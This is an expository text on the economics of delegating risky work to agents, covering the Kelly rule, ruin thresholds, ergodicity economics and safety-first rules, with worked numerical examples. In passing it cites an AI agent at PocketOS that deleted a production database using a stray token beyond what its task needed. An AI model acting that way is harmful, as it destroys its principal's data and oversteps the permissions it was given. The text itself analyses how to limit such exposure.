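### Putting a value on ruin

The formula for V assumes that the principal gets nothing after ruin. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, objects to assumptions of this kind. Kirk describes a game by its states, the actions available in each, the players' information and the probabilities of moving between states. Some states are absorbing failures, which the game can't leave once it enters them. If the payoffs cover only the states before failure, the game doesn't determine what the periods after failure are worth. An analyst who wants one total for each strategy must supply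 that value from outside the game, and the choice of value can change how the strategies rank.

The worked case is sensitive to this choice because its two options are nearly equal in value. If ruin also brings a penalty of 100, the agent's value falls from 500 to about 450 and the human process is better. If the principal can instead salvage 100 after ruin, the agent's value rises to about 550 and delegating is better.

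Kirk instead judges survival and payoff separately. Continuation is the list of probabilities that the principal survives past the first period, past the second, and so on. Performance is the expected discounted payoff given that the principal survives forever. The rule compares options by the chance of surviving the first period, then the second if the first are equal, and so on. It considers performance only if every survival probability is the same. Unlike an infinite penalty for ruin, this rule distinguishes a large chance of ruin from a small one.

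The rule produces strange results when applied to delegation. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the principal on the first job and is certain to do so on the second, while another has a 2 in 10,000 chance on every job. The rule ranks the first agent higher because it is slightly safer on the first job. Under the rule, a one-in-a-trillion improvement in first-period survival also outweighs any loss of productivity. If every option has a constant chance of ruin, however small, ruin is eventually certain under all of them. Kirk sets performance to minus infinity in that case, so productivity cannot break a tie even between options with identical chances of ruin.

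Kirk presents the priority of survival as a consequence of three conditions, but they do not imply it. The conditions are that the ranking of options must not change with the payoffs assigned after failure, must depend only on what happens if the principal survives, and must agree with expected utility when options have the same probability of survival. A rule that multiplies the probability of surviving forever by the expected payoff given survival ignores everything after failure and agrees with expected utility when survival probabilities are equal, yet it lets a high enough payoff compensate for a lower chance of survival. Kirk's exact wording of the second condition does exclude this rule, because it requires indifference between options that differ only in their chance of survival. That wording also excludes Kirk's own rule, which is not indifferent between such options.

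Assigning ruin a finite value answers the objection in most business decisions. Kirk accepts that an analyst can always assign one "by fiat" and objects only that it comes from outside the game. But a real firm need not choose the value arbitrarily, because it can estimate the consequences of bankruptcy: the owners lose their stake, the creditors recover part of what they are owed, and the staff look for other work. A description of the decision that leaves these out is incomplete, and including them makes the comparison possible again. Kirk also acknowledges coherent ways to weigh survival against payoff, such as bounded utility, that give up at least one of the formal requirements behind the paper's impossibility results. One of those requirements is that even the smallest advantage in survival should eventually outweigh any difference in payoff, which a principal willing to accept some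 risk of bankruptcy would reject.

The objection is more serious when the failure is a death or a catastrophe for many people. The loss can't be estimated from financial accounts, and people who agree on every probability may still choose differently because they value the loss differently. A principal can at least calculate what value placed on ruin would change its decision, then ask whether the people who would bear the loss would accept that value.

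## How much exposure does the Kelly rule allow?

A principal can often choose how much damage an agent is able to do, as well as whether to delegate. The Kelly rule is a formula for that amount. It comes from gambling, where it sets how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet.

### A favourable bet, repeated

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even money and wins each bet with probability 0.55. Every dollar staked has an expected profit of 10 cents, so staking everything in every round maximises expected wealth. After ten rounds, expected wealth is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the starting sum. But the gambler has money left only if they win all ten rounds, and the probability of that is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. The whole expected value comes from that one outcome, in which the gambler has 1,024 times the starting sum.

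Suppose instead that the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after k wins in n rounds the starting sum has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)ᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the share of rounds won approaches 0.55, so the average growth per round approaches

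G(f) = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth in one round. Its slope is 0.55/(1 + f) − 0.45/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The Kelly stake is therefore 10% of current wealth.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds, from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% | $43 |
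| 10% | 1% | 0.50% | $150 |
| 20% | 2% | −0.01% | $0.87 |
| 30% | 3% | −1.6% | practically nothing |
| 100% | 10% | ruin | $0 |

Expected wealth rises with every increase in the stake, while median wealth peaks at a stake of 10%. Doubling the Kelly stake removes all the growth in median wealth, so a gambler who keeps staking 20% on this favourable bet will slowly lose money.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

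Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived the rule for a gambler who receives results over a noisy private wire while bets are still open. With probability one, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximising fraction eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Kelly wrote that this is because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, regardless of how the gambler values money. Later ergodicity arguments take this idea much further.

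Kelly's proof did not cover gamblers who vary their stakes as the game goes on. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981) point out in *Optimal strategies for repeated games* that the long-run growth rate is also a coarse measure. A fortune that stays at $1 and one that reaches e^√n dollars after n bets both have a long-run growth rate of zero, because √n/n shrinks to zero as n grows, yet after 10,000 bets the second is e¹⁰⁰ times as large.

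In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman (1961) compared the Kelly gambler's fortune with that of a rival who may use any strategy, including one that responds to past results. The ratio of the rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's approaches a finite limit, whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival's strategy does not come close to the Kelly rule in the long run, the ratio goes to zero. Breiman also showed, under a technical condition, that as a target fortune grows, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it.

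These results concern the limit of a very long game. Finkelstein and Whitley prove that, for any finite number of rounds, the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's is at most 1. But many rivals reach exactly 1, including the gambler who stakes everything. In one round of the coin game, that gambler has a 55% chance of holding $2 when the Kelly gambler holds $1.10, and otherwise holds nothing, so the expected ratio is 0.55 × 2/1.10 = 1. The expected ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to a rival's distinguishes the Kelly gambler from these rivals, because it is always at least 1 and equals 1 only if both have played the same way.

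### From stakes to permissions

Kelly suggested that the theory might apply outside gambling wherever people can reinvest their profits and vary the amount they put at risk. A principal that delegates can vary its exposure by limiting the money an agent may spend, the number of customer accounts it manages, or the share of records it can change or delete.

Suppose the agent in the running example can work at any scale, with savings and possible losses in the same proportion as before. Each job then saves $0.0002 for every dollar exposed, and still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying everything exposed. If the principal exposes a fraction f of its wealth, its long-run growth per job is approximately

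0.0002 f + 0.0001 ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f is one half. For rare failures, the Kelly exposure is roughly one minus the ratio of expected loss to gain, here 1 − $100/$200. The firm worth $500,000 could expose $250,000 and save $50 a job. The firm worth $2 million could expose $1 million, which is exactly the original offer.

Half of a firm's wealth is a lot to risk on a single routine job, but the Kelly rule permits it because failure is rare and leaves the firm with something to rebuild from. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a more extreme case, in which the investor Mohnish Pabrai considered an investment with an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba thinks a stake much smaller than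 97.5% is appropriate, given other opportunities, possible errors in the probabilities and the risk of short-term losses.

A principal can sometimes remove some of an agent's access without losing any of the gain from delegating, whereas a gambler who halves the stake also halves the winnings. For example, the PocketOS agent did not need permission to delete production data for its work in the test environment. Other jobs, such as moving an entire database to a new host, may be impossible with access to only part of the database.

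Splitting a firm's accounts among ten agents cuts the amount at stake to a tenth only if the agents do not share a flaw that could make them all fail at once. The firm also has to revise permissions as its wealth changes. After losing half its wealth, it should halve the amount an agent can destroy, but permissions usually stay in place until somebody removes them.

The case for the Kelly rule also depends on reinvestment. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise expected value, because a loss this week does not reduce next week's stake. A department of a very large company is in a similar position if head office collects its savings and replaces its losses each year. The expected gain of $100 a job is the right figure for that department to use.

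### When the offer is all or nothing

In the original example the principal cannot scale the job down. It must accept a possible loss of $1 million or keep the task. The logarithmic rule then compares expected log wealth with and without the job. For a principal with wealth W, delegating is better if

0.9999 ln(W + 200) + 0.0001 ln(W − 999,800) > ln W.

The second term uses $999,800 because the principal still receives the $200 when a job fails. The value of one job to the principal is the sure gain or loss that would have the same effect on log wealth.

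| Wealth | Wealth after a failure | Value of one job |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | none | minus infinity in log wealth: refuse |
| $1 million | $200 | −$652 |
| $1.2 million | $200,200 | −$15 |
| $1.255 million | $255,200 | about zero |
| $2 million | $1,000,200 | $61 |
| $1 billion | about $999 million | $99.95 |

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so no gain can compensate for any chance of losing everything. Under the rule, a firm worth $1 million or less rejects the job, and a firm accepts it only if it is worth more than about $1.255 million. The firm worth $2 million accepts the job but values it at $61, compared with $83 under square-root utility.

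The refusal at $500,000 depends on treating bankruptcy as zero wealth. If the owners kept $10,000 after bankruptcy, the fall in log wealth would be ln(50), or about 3.9. Multiplied by 0.0001, that is slightly less than the gain of 0.0004 from the $200, so the rule would allow the job. It would allow the job whenever the owners kept more than about $9,200. This calculation leaves out the creditors and the firm's future profits, which can reverse the decision again.

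### A threshold above zero

Many principals have to stop well before their wealth reaches zero, for instance because a lender closes the business or a regulator withdraws a licence. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, add such a threshold to the Kelly problem. The principal chooses a fixed fraction f at the start and keeps it until a final date T. If wealth ever falls to the threshold H, the process ends and the principal receives a residual value S, which is smaller than H. The aim is to choose f to maximise

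E[ln X],

where X is wealth at date T if the principal stayed above H throughout, and S if it did not.

In a continuous version of the model, where wealth moves without jumps, the best fraction is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever wealth could reach the threshold before T. If wealth reaches the threshold, the principal takes the drop from H to S and misses the growth in the time that remained. Raising f makes an early end more likely, and with it a long period of missed growth. The growth curve is almost flat near the Kelly fraction, so a slightly smaller exposure gives up very little growth and meaningfully reduces the chance of stopping.

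How far the best exposure falls below the Kelly fraction depends on the distance to the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues measure as ln(W₀/H), where W₀ is starting wealth and H is the threshold. For the same 55% bet, the Kelly fraction is 10%. Over a very long horizon, the best exposure is about 6.8% at a distance of 1 (wealth 2.7 times the threshold) and 8.3% at a distance of 2 (7.4 times). When liquidation is costly, the best exposure first falls as the horizon lengthens, then recovers towards these figures because the drop to S happens only once and matters less as growth accumulates.

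By their formula for the continuous model, a principal at full Kelly exposure with starting wealth W₀ has a chance of H/W₀ of ever falling to the threshold H. There is therefore a 50% chance that its wealth will fall to half its starting level at some point. At half the Kelly exposure, the formula becomes (H/W₀)³, and the chance of the same fall is 12.5%.

Someone who did not know about the threshold could mistake this caution for a preference for safety. Economists often describe such preferences with a risk-aversion coefficient, where 0 means risk neutrality and 1 means logarithmic utility. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, the principal behaves as if its coefficient were about 1.5, although its objective is still logarithmic. Two firms may therefore grant an agent different permissions only because one has a smaller buffer.

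An agent's failure usually causes a sudden loss rather than a gradual decline, so the size of that loss relative to the firm's buffer is decisive. Suppose a lender will close the $2 million firm if its wealth falls to $1.2 million, leaving the owners $600,000. One $1 million failure would trigger the closure, so under the logarithmic rule the job is now worth about −$41. If the firm can scale the job so that a failure costs slightly less than $800,000, it would survive the failure, and the job is worth about $58. That is only $3 less than the $61 the job was worth without the lender.

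Jumps can also reverse the result, making the best exposure larger than the Kelly fraction. In one case that Zhang and colleagues calculate, the threshold is 100, the residual value is 90 and current wealth is 105. With an exposure of 22%, one loss takes wealth to about 82, but the principal receives 90, so it is better off jumping past the threshold than bearing the full loss. Zhang and colleagues caution that their model contains no creditor or other party who pays the difference, whereas in a firm somebody does. If creditors or customers bear losses beyond the owners' stake, as happens under limited liability in many firms, the owners have an incentive to choose more exposure than they would if they bore all the losses themselves.

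### Is growth the right aim?

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly gambler is virtually certain to end a long game richer than others, but denied that this makes the strategy best. For any utility function proportional to a power of wealth, the Kelly strategy falls short of the best one however long the game lasts, and does not even become a good approximation to it. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson again conceded that the Kelly gambler will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays, but his own tastes for risk still gave him reason to play differently.

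The coin game shows how both statements can be true. Take a gambler whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, which makes heavy losses count for more than they do under the logarithm. At the Kelly stake, the expected value of 1/wealth changes in each round by a factor of

0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This gambler's expected utility is therefore exactly the same as if they had never played. That remains true after 1,000 rounds, even though median wealth has grown 150-fold, because the few runs that end badly cancel the benefit of the many that end well. The best stake for this gambler is about 5%, half the Kelly stake, however long the game lasts. For the same reason, a firm with this utility function refuses the job in the running example if its wealth is below about $2 million, the level at which the job is a full Kelly exposure.

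Ziemba, who defends the Kelly rule, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct. He also cites the economist Harry Markowitz's reply that the Kelly strategy does become optimal as the game lengthens if an investor cares about the growth rate achieved rather than final wealth. That aim is coherent, but the mathematics does not require a principal to adopt it.

The rule is more useful as an upper limit. A principal that can vary the scale should never expose more than the Kelly fraction if it is at least as risk-averse as logarithmic utility implies. A less risk-averse principal may reasonably expose more than that. For example, a firm worth exactly $1 million would accept the job with square-root utility but reject it with logarithmic utility. By accepting, it gets a higher expected value but slower long-run growth, or even long-run decline.

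### Errors in the probabilities

The Kelly fraction is only as accurate as the estimate of p. Suppose a firm believes that the agent fails once in 10,000 jobs and exposes half its wealth each time. The firm's wealth will shrink in the long run if the true chance of failure is higher than about 1 in 6,900, which is less than twice the firm's estimate. Every job still has a positive expected value until the chance reaches 1 in 5,000.

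Many investors therefore use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount and keeping the rest in cash. At half Kelly, the firm exposes a quarter of its wealth and keeps growing if the true chance is below about 1 in 5,750. If its original estimate was right, it still achieves 69% of the maximum growth rate.

Ziemba reports a simulation of the same trade-off in which 1,000 gamblers each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake.

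| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Highest final wealth | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Finished with more than $1,000 | 87% | 95% |
| Finished with more than $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

Half Kelly lowered the median by more than half and cut the share of gamblers who failed to finish ahead from 13% to under 5%. These gamblers knew their true odds. A principal that misjudges the odds has more reason to limit its exposure, but halving the exposure can't correct a large mistake. A record of 1,000 jobs without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and at that rate even the smallest exposure to this agent produces no growth.

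### How long is the long run?

Kelly's theorem does not apply to a game with a fixed end. Kelly wrote that the best stake in such a game depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. For the coin game, however, Breiman showed that the Kelly gambler's chance of reaching a given target within n rounds approaches the best possible chance as n grows.

*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that the Kelly strategy can come to dominate in a moderate number of plays when risk is low, but can take a very large number in risky situations, such as many business ventures. In the coin game, a gambler at full Kelly has a 62% chance of being ahead of a gambler at half Kelly after 100 rounds, 79% after 1,000 and 99% after 10,000.

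The wait is much longer when failures are rare. In the scalable version of the running example, a firm at full Kelly needs about a million jobs, or 4,000 years at 250 jobs a year, to have a 99% chance of being ahead of a firm at half Kelly.

Over the periods in which managers judge one another, the most exposed firm usually looks best. Suppose one firm exposes 90% of its wealth on each job and another exposes the Kelly fraction of 50%. The 90% firm's wealth shrinks in the long run, but the firm has a 78% chance of being ahead after ten years, because that is the chance of no failure in 2,500 jobs. Its lead over those years is not evidence that it chose the better exposure.

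### Losses larger than the stake

Finkelstein and Whitley explicitly assume that a gambler can lose no more than the amount invested, but they allow a broad reading of "amount invested" for activities such as selling borrowed shares. Ziemba adds that a Kelly gambler cannot go bankrupt if they never borrow and their money is infinitely divisible, while one who borrows to bet can lose many times their wealth.

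An agent's spending limit is therefore a poor measure of the stake. An agent with a budget of $1,000 can send confidential records to the wrong person or, with a stray token like the one at PocketOS, delete a database. To apply the Kelly rule, a principal has to count every loss a failure could cause, including damages the principal would owe to others.

If an agent has any chance of destroying everything the principal owns, expected log wealth is minus infinity, even if the principal has set a written limit. Like a rule that counts ruin as infinitely bad, the Kelly rule then cannot rank the agent against an employee who could do the same damage. To use the Kelly rule, the principal first has to cap the loss reliably or assign a finite value to bankruptcy.

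## Do ergodicity arguments refute expected value?

Kelly derived his rule for gamblers who reinvest their winnings. In a research programme they call ergodicity economics, the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators use similar mathematics to argue much more broadly that expected value misleads a single decision-maker, because it averages over many possible outcomes and the decision-maker lives through only one. If they are right, the expected gain of $100 a job may mean little to a firm that has only its own wealth to rely on.

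### The coin game

A quantity is ergodic if its average for one individual over a long time equals its average over many individuals at one moment. For example, the share of heads in fair coin tosses is about half whether one person tosses a million times or a million people toss once each.

Wealth is often not ergodic. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters (2019) describes a game in which heads raises a player's wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. Suppose many players each start with $100 and keep everything in the game. After one round, half have $150 and half have $60, an average of $105. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After three rounds, of every eight players, one has $337.50, three have $135, three have $54 and one has $21.60. The average is now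 $115.76, and the luckiest eighth hold 36% of all the money.

Average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a player gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
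|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about $10²³ | practically nothing | 0.01% |

After 100 rounds, more than half of the average comes from the roughly 1 player in 62,000 who throws at least 71 heads.

Each round's change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic in this game, unlike wealth itself. The change is +0.405 on heads and −0.511 on tails, so it averages −0.053 both for one player over many rounds and for many players in a single round.

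### Peters's case against expected value

In Peters's account, economic theory began with the advice to choose whatever has the highest expected wealth. That advice favours playing every round of the coin game, yet nearly everyone who keeps playing loses almost everything. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced wealth with utility, which allows a cautious person to refuse such gambles. Peters thinks Bernoulli fixed the wrong problem. In his view, the mistake was to average over outcomes that the person will never experience, and economists have used psychology ever since to explain behaviour that depends on time. He argues that an expected value describes what happens to a large group that pools its winnings, whereas an individual can't collect from the "multiverse clones" who got the other outcomes.

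Peters proposes that people maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time, as he had already argued in a 2016 paper with Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics. The growth rate is

g = Δv(x) / Δt,

where x is wealth, t is time and v is a function that depends on how wealth changes. If gains and losses are fixed sums, as with wages, v(x) is simply x. If they are shares of current wealth, as with reinvested profits, v(x) is ln x and the advice is the same as Kelly's.

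Risk aversion then needs no psychological explanation. A person who always maximises growth looks bold when the stakes are fixed sums and cautious when they are shares of wealth. A rich person looks bolder than a poor one because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of their wealth. "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are," Peters writes. He credits the underlying mathematics to Kelly and to much earlier writers, and says his own contribution is to frame it as a question of ergodicity.

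### Matching growth rates to utility functions

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) show that maximising growth and maximising expected utility lead to the same choices if some transformation v of wealth has a long-run growth rate, that rate is ergodic, and v is also the person's utility function.

To find v, they look for a transformation that turns the ups and downs of wealth into steps of constant size. If b(x) is the size of the random swings at wealth x, the slope of v must be inversely proportional to it:

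v′(x) = β / b(x), for some constant β.

In the coin game, the swings are proportional to wealth, so the slope is proportional to 1/x and v is the logarithm.

| Random swings in wealth | Matching utility function | Apparent attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same size at every level of wealth | Linear | Neutral |
| Proportional to the square root of wealth | Square root | Mildly averse |
| Proportional to wealth | Logarithmic | More averse |
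| Shrinking exponentially as wealth rises | Exponential | Risk-seeking |

Not every process has a matching function, because the average drift of wealth must also fit its swings in a particular way.

This result weakens the claim that ergodicity refutes expected utility, because a growth maximiser in the coin game is an expected-utility maximiser with a logarithmic utility function. Peters and Adamou themselves offer growth maximisation as an alternative foundation for expected utility. They also make the stronger claim that anyone who maximises the expected value of a different utility function is certain to lose utility over time.

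The coin game contradicts this stronger claim if players can choose how much to stake. Long-run growth is highest, at 0.62% a round, for a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time, and is negative for one who stakes more than half. A player whose utility is minus one divided by wealth would stake about 12%. That player gives up some growth for safety, but their wealth, and so their utility, still grows in the long run, with wealth growing at about 0.47% a round.

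In the running example, the growth rule's answer depends on how wealth is modelled. The $200 and the $1 million are fixed sums, so for a very large company that cannot go bankrupt, v(x) is x. Under the rule, the company should then delegate for an expected gain of $100 a job, as it should under expected value. If a firm instead scales the agent's access in proportion to the firm's wealth, the rule becomes Kelly's.

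The rule gives no answer for the firm worth $500,000 because the firm's long-run growth rate depends on luck, which violates the second of Peters and Adamou's conditions. Even if the firm keeps all its savings, it may eventually go bankrupt, after which its wealth stops growing. If it never goes bankrupt, its wealth grows by $100 a job in the long run. Ruin makes wealth non-ergodic, but that alone does not tell the firm how large a chance of ruin to accept.

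### The economists' reply

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, deny that expected utility assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and the decision can be a single choice by one person. The average can be a sensible way to rank options even if nobody receives it, and whenever people weigh a risk, they imagine outcomes that never happen. Doctor, Wakker and Wang argue that only Peters's theory needs an assumption about how a process behaves over time.

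They also argue that ranking options by growth rate can give absurd results. In their example, a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds.

- Process A multiplies wealth by 1/1,000 in every round, with certainty. The person ends with a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ with probability 0.0001. The person has a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million and otherwise ends with practically nothing.

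Virtually everyone would prefer B. But in powers of ten, the average growth per round is −3 for A and

(0.9999 × 1) − (0.0001 × 200,000) ≈ −19

for B, so the growth rule selects A. Over thousands of rounds this would be less strange, because B would probably destroy the person's wealth at some point. Over three rounds it is plainly bad advice. Logarithmic utility selects A too, since it has no lower limit, but expected-utility theory does not require anyone to use a logarithm.

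The appeal to the long run creates a similar problem when options grow in different ways. Peters and Adamou start from the principle that a person should choose the process that is almost certain to leave them richer if they wait long enough. Taken literally, this favours $1,000 that grows by 0.01% a year over an income of $1 million a year. The $1,000 overtakes the accumulated income only after about 190,000 years.

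Peters (2020) answered the economists in the same journal, in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. His 2026 paper with Adamou repeats his central complaint, that an average over imagined worlds is irrelevant to a person unless something connects it to what that person will experience. The complaint has force against someone who maximises expected money because it will "average out", but much less against von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which does not rely on averaging out.

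Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth rule with expected utility on a standard problem, how much of one's wealth to invest in shares. Let m be the expected return on shares minus the safe interest rate, and σ their volatility. An investor following the growth rule invests a fraction m/σ². Under expected utility the fraction is m/(γσ²), where γ is the investor's risk-aversion coefficient, so the two theories agree only if γ is 1. If m is 4% and σ is 20%, an investor following the growth rule puts all of their wealth into shares, while an expected-utility investor with a γ of 2 puts in half.

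Toda then considers someone who earns, spends and saves through youth, middle age and retirement. Economists can solve this problem once they specify the person's preferences, but Toda finds no answer in ergodicity economics. This is a serious gap for a firm too, because its owners usually take out some profits along the way. Toda's charge of pseudoscience is less convincing. It is based largely on a lack of testable predictions, but Toda accepts that the investment rule is testable in principle, and experimenters have tested another prediction directly.

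Ford and Kay (2023) are less dismissive. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, they describe the programme as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory, in particular by assuming that it applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains.

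### The Copenhagen experiments

If risk aversion comes from circumstances, the same person should become more cautious when gambles change from fixed sums to shares of wealth. Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2021). On each of two days, each participant received about $155 and learned how a set of images changed their wealth. The images added or subtracted fixed sums on one day and multiplied wealth on the other. Participants then made 312 choices a day, each between two fifty-fifty gambles, without seeing the results. At the end of each day, the experimenters applied ten randomly selected outcomes to each participant's money.

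The experimenters estimated each person's risk-aversion coefficient from these choices. Growth maximisation predicts a coefficient of 0 for fixed sums and 1 for multiples. The most likely values across the group were 0.15 and 1.15 respectively, and every participant's coefficient was higher for multiples than for fixed sums.

Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, objected that the analysis treated each gamble as if it were the only one and paid out immediately. Participants received only a final sum, so expected utility should apply to that sum. Multiplicative growth in wealth is also harder to work out mentally, and people are often more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) also notes that critics wanted a comparison with expected utility over many periods.

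Later experiments found similar shifts. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found greater caution with multiplied wealth only when people had to decide quickly. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the Copenhagen design, with the analysis registered in advance. The 58 participants could see their wealth change after every choice and were paid in proportion to their final wealth in the game. The estimated coefficients were 0.10 and 1.06, and again every participant shifted in the predicted direction. Personality still mattered, since participants who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other.

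The replication is strong evidence that people adapt to the way wealth changes. Showing them their wealth also removes one source of confusion about the odds. But the replication is not independent, because Peters and Oliver Hulme, a co-author of the first experiment, both worked on it. It also compares growth maximisation with a version of expected utility that applies one fixed coefficient to each gamble separately, so the objection about final sums remains. How 58 people gambled for small sums is also weak guidance on how a firm should choose.

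### AI agents trained on expected return

Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its expected total reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, examine what happens when the reward is not ergodic. Their main example is a version of Peters's coin game in which the agent chooses what share of its wealth to stake. Staking everything maximises the expected return, but all ten simulated agents that did so ended with almost nothing. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, also lost wealth, but less of it.

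The paper describes three remedies, each of which produced better results in the coin game:

- Transform the reward. The algorithm estimates a suitable transformation from past returns and trains the agent on changes in the transformed return. It needs a whole sequence of returns before it can start.
- Add growth to the objective. The agent maximises a weighted mix of expected return and an estimate of its long-run growth rate, based on the geometric mean of recent results. This version works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.
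- Train over longer sequences. The agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode, so it learns from the accumulated result. The rewards stay the same, but the agent has to learn how its situation changes over time, which is difficult in complex environments.

Researchers have tried these methods only in simple environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The first remedy is a small change, because the agent still maximises an expected value, but of a reward transformed by what an economist would call a utility function.

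Baumann and colleagues open with an example that resembles delegation more closely. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for each step. A direct route takes ten steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that somebody in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes twenty steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

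The example is a good argument against judging trips one at a time, but not against expected value. The expected total from n trips is 80n by the safe route and

8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

by the direct one. From 23 trips onward, the safe route has the higher expected total as well. Counting the lost future deliveries is enough to correct the mistake, just as counting lost profits corrected the calculation for a firm facing bankruptcy.

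Training on averages can also produce an agent that suits none of the settings it might work in. If the robot might work in either a small town or a big city, where the risks differ, the policy with the best average reward may be wrong for both. A developer that trains one agent for firms with very different buffers has a similar problem, unless the agent can learn which kind of firm it is working for.

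### A fleet's average and one firm's result

Suppose a vendor supplies the agent in the running example to 1,000 firms, each worth $500,000 and delegating 250 jobs a year. The vendor can truthfully report that its customers gain about $25,000 a year on average. But no firm is likely to have a result close to that, because about 975 firms save $50,000 and about 25 lose $1 million and go bankrupt. A firm that reads the average as a forecast of its own year makes the mistake Peters warns about.

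If firms shared their gains and losses, each would get the average result. In the coin game, two players who toss separate coins and divide their combined wealth equally after every round lose 0.2% a round in the long run. Three players gain 1.6%, ten gain 4.0%, and a very large group gains almost 5%. But if a single toss decides the result for everyone, sharing doesn't help, and the group shrinks by 5% a round whatever its size. Jakub Steiner, Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson make a related distinction in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*. They link utility maximisation to growth under risks that strike individuals separately, and the growth-optimal portfolio to risks that strike everyone together. Firms whose agents run on the same model may face both kinds of risk.

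The long-run growth rate can also be a poor forecast when failures are rare. Firms that risk 90% of their wealth on each job shrink in the long run, yet most go more than two decades without a failure. A principal therefore needs to consider the whole range of possible results over the period it cares about, including the chance of ruin.

The coin game is therefore a good reason not to maximise expected money one job at a time when losses reduce what the principal can earn later. Expected-utility theory already allows for this through the choice of utility function and the value of the lost future. Ergodicity arguments add no axiom requiring a principal to maximise growth.

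## How do safety-first rules limit the chance of disaster?

Under a safety-first rule, the principal sets a level of wealth that it must not fall to, limits the probability of falling that far, and only then compares gains. A long-run growth rate does not specify how large a chance of ruin to accept. The economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule in 1952, and later versions differ mainly in how much weight they give to gains.

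### Minimising the probability of disaster

Roy's rule is to choose the option with the lowest probability of ending at or below the disaster level. For the firm worth $500,000, that level is zero, and a single failure would wipe out everything it has. If people can do the work with no risk of ruin, then under the rule the firm should not use the agent, however much it saves. If people have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the same loss, twice the agent's chance, the rule favors delegating every job, even if the agent saves nothing.

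Roy did not assume that an investor knows the probability of every outcome. His method needs only the mean m and standard deviation σ of final wealth. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of ending at or below a disaster level d, where d is lower than m, is at most

σ² / (m − d)².

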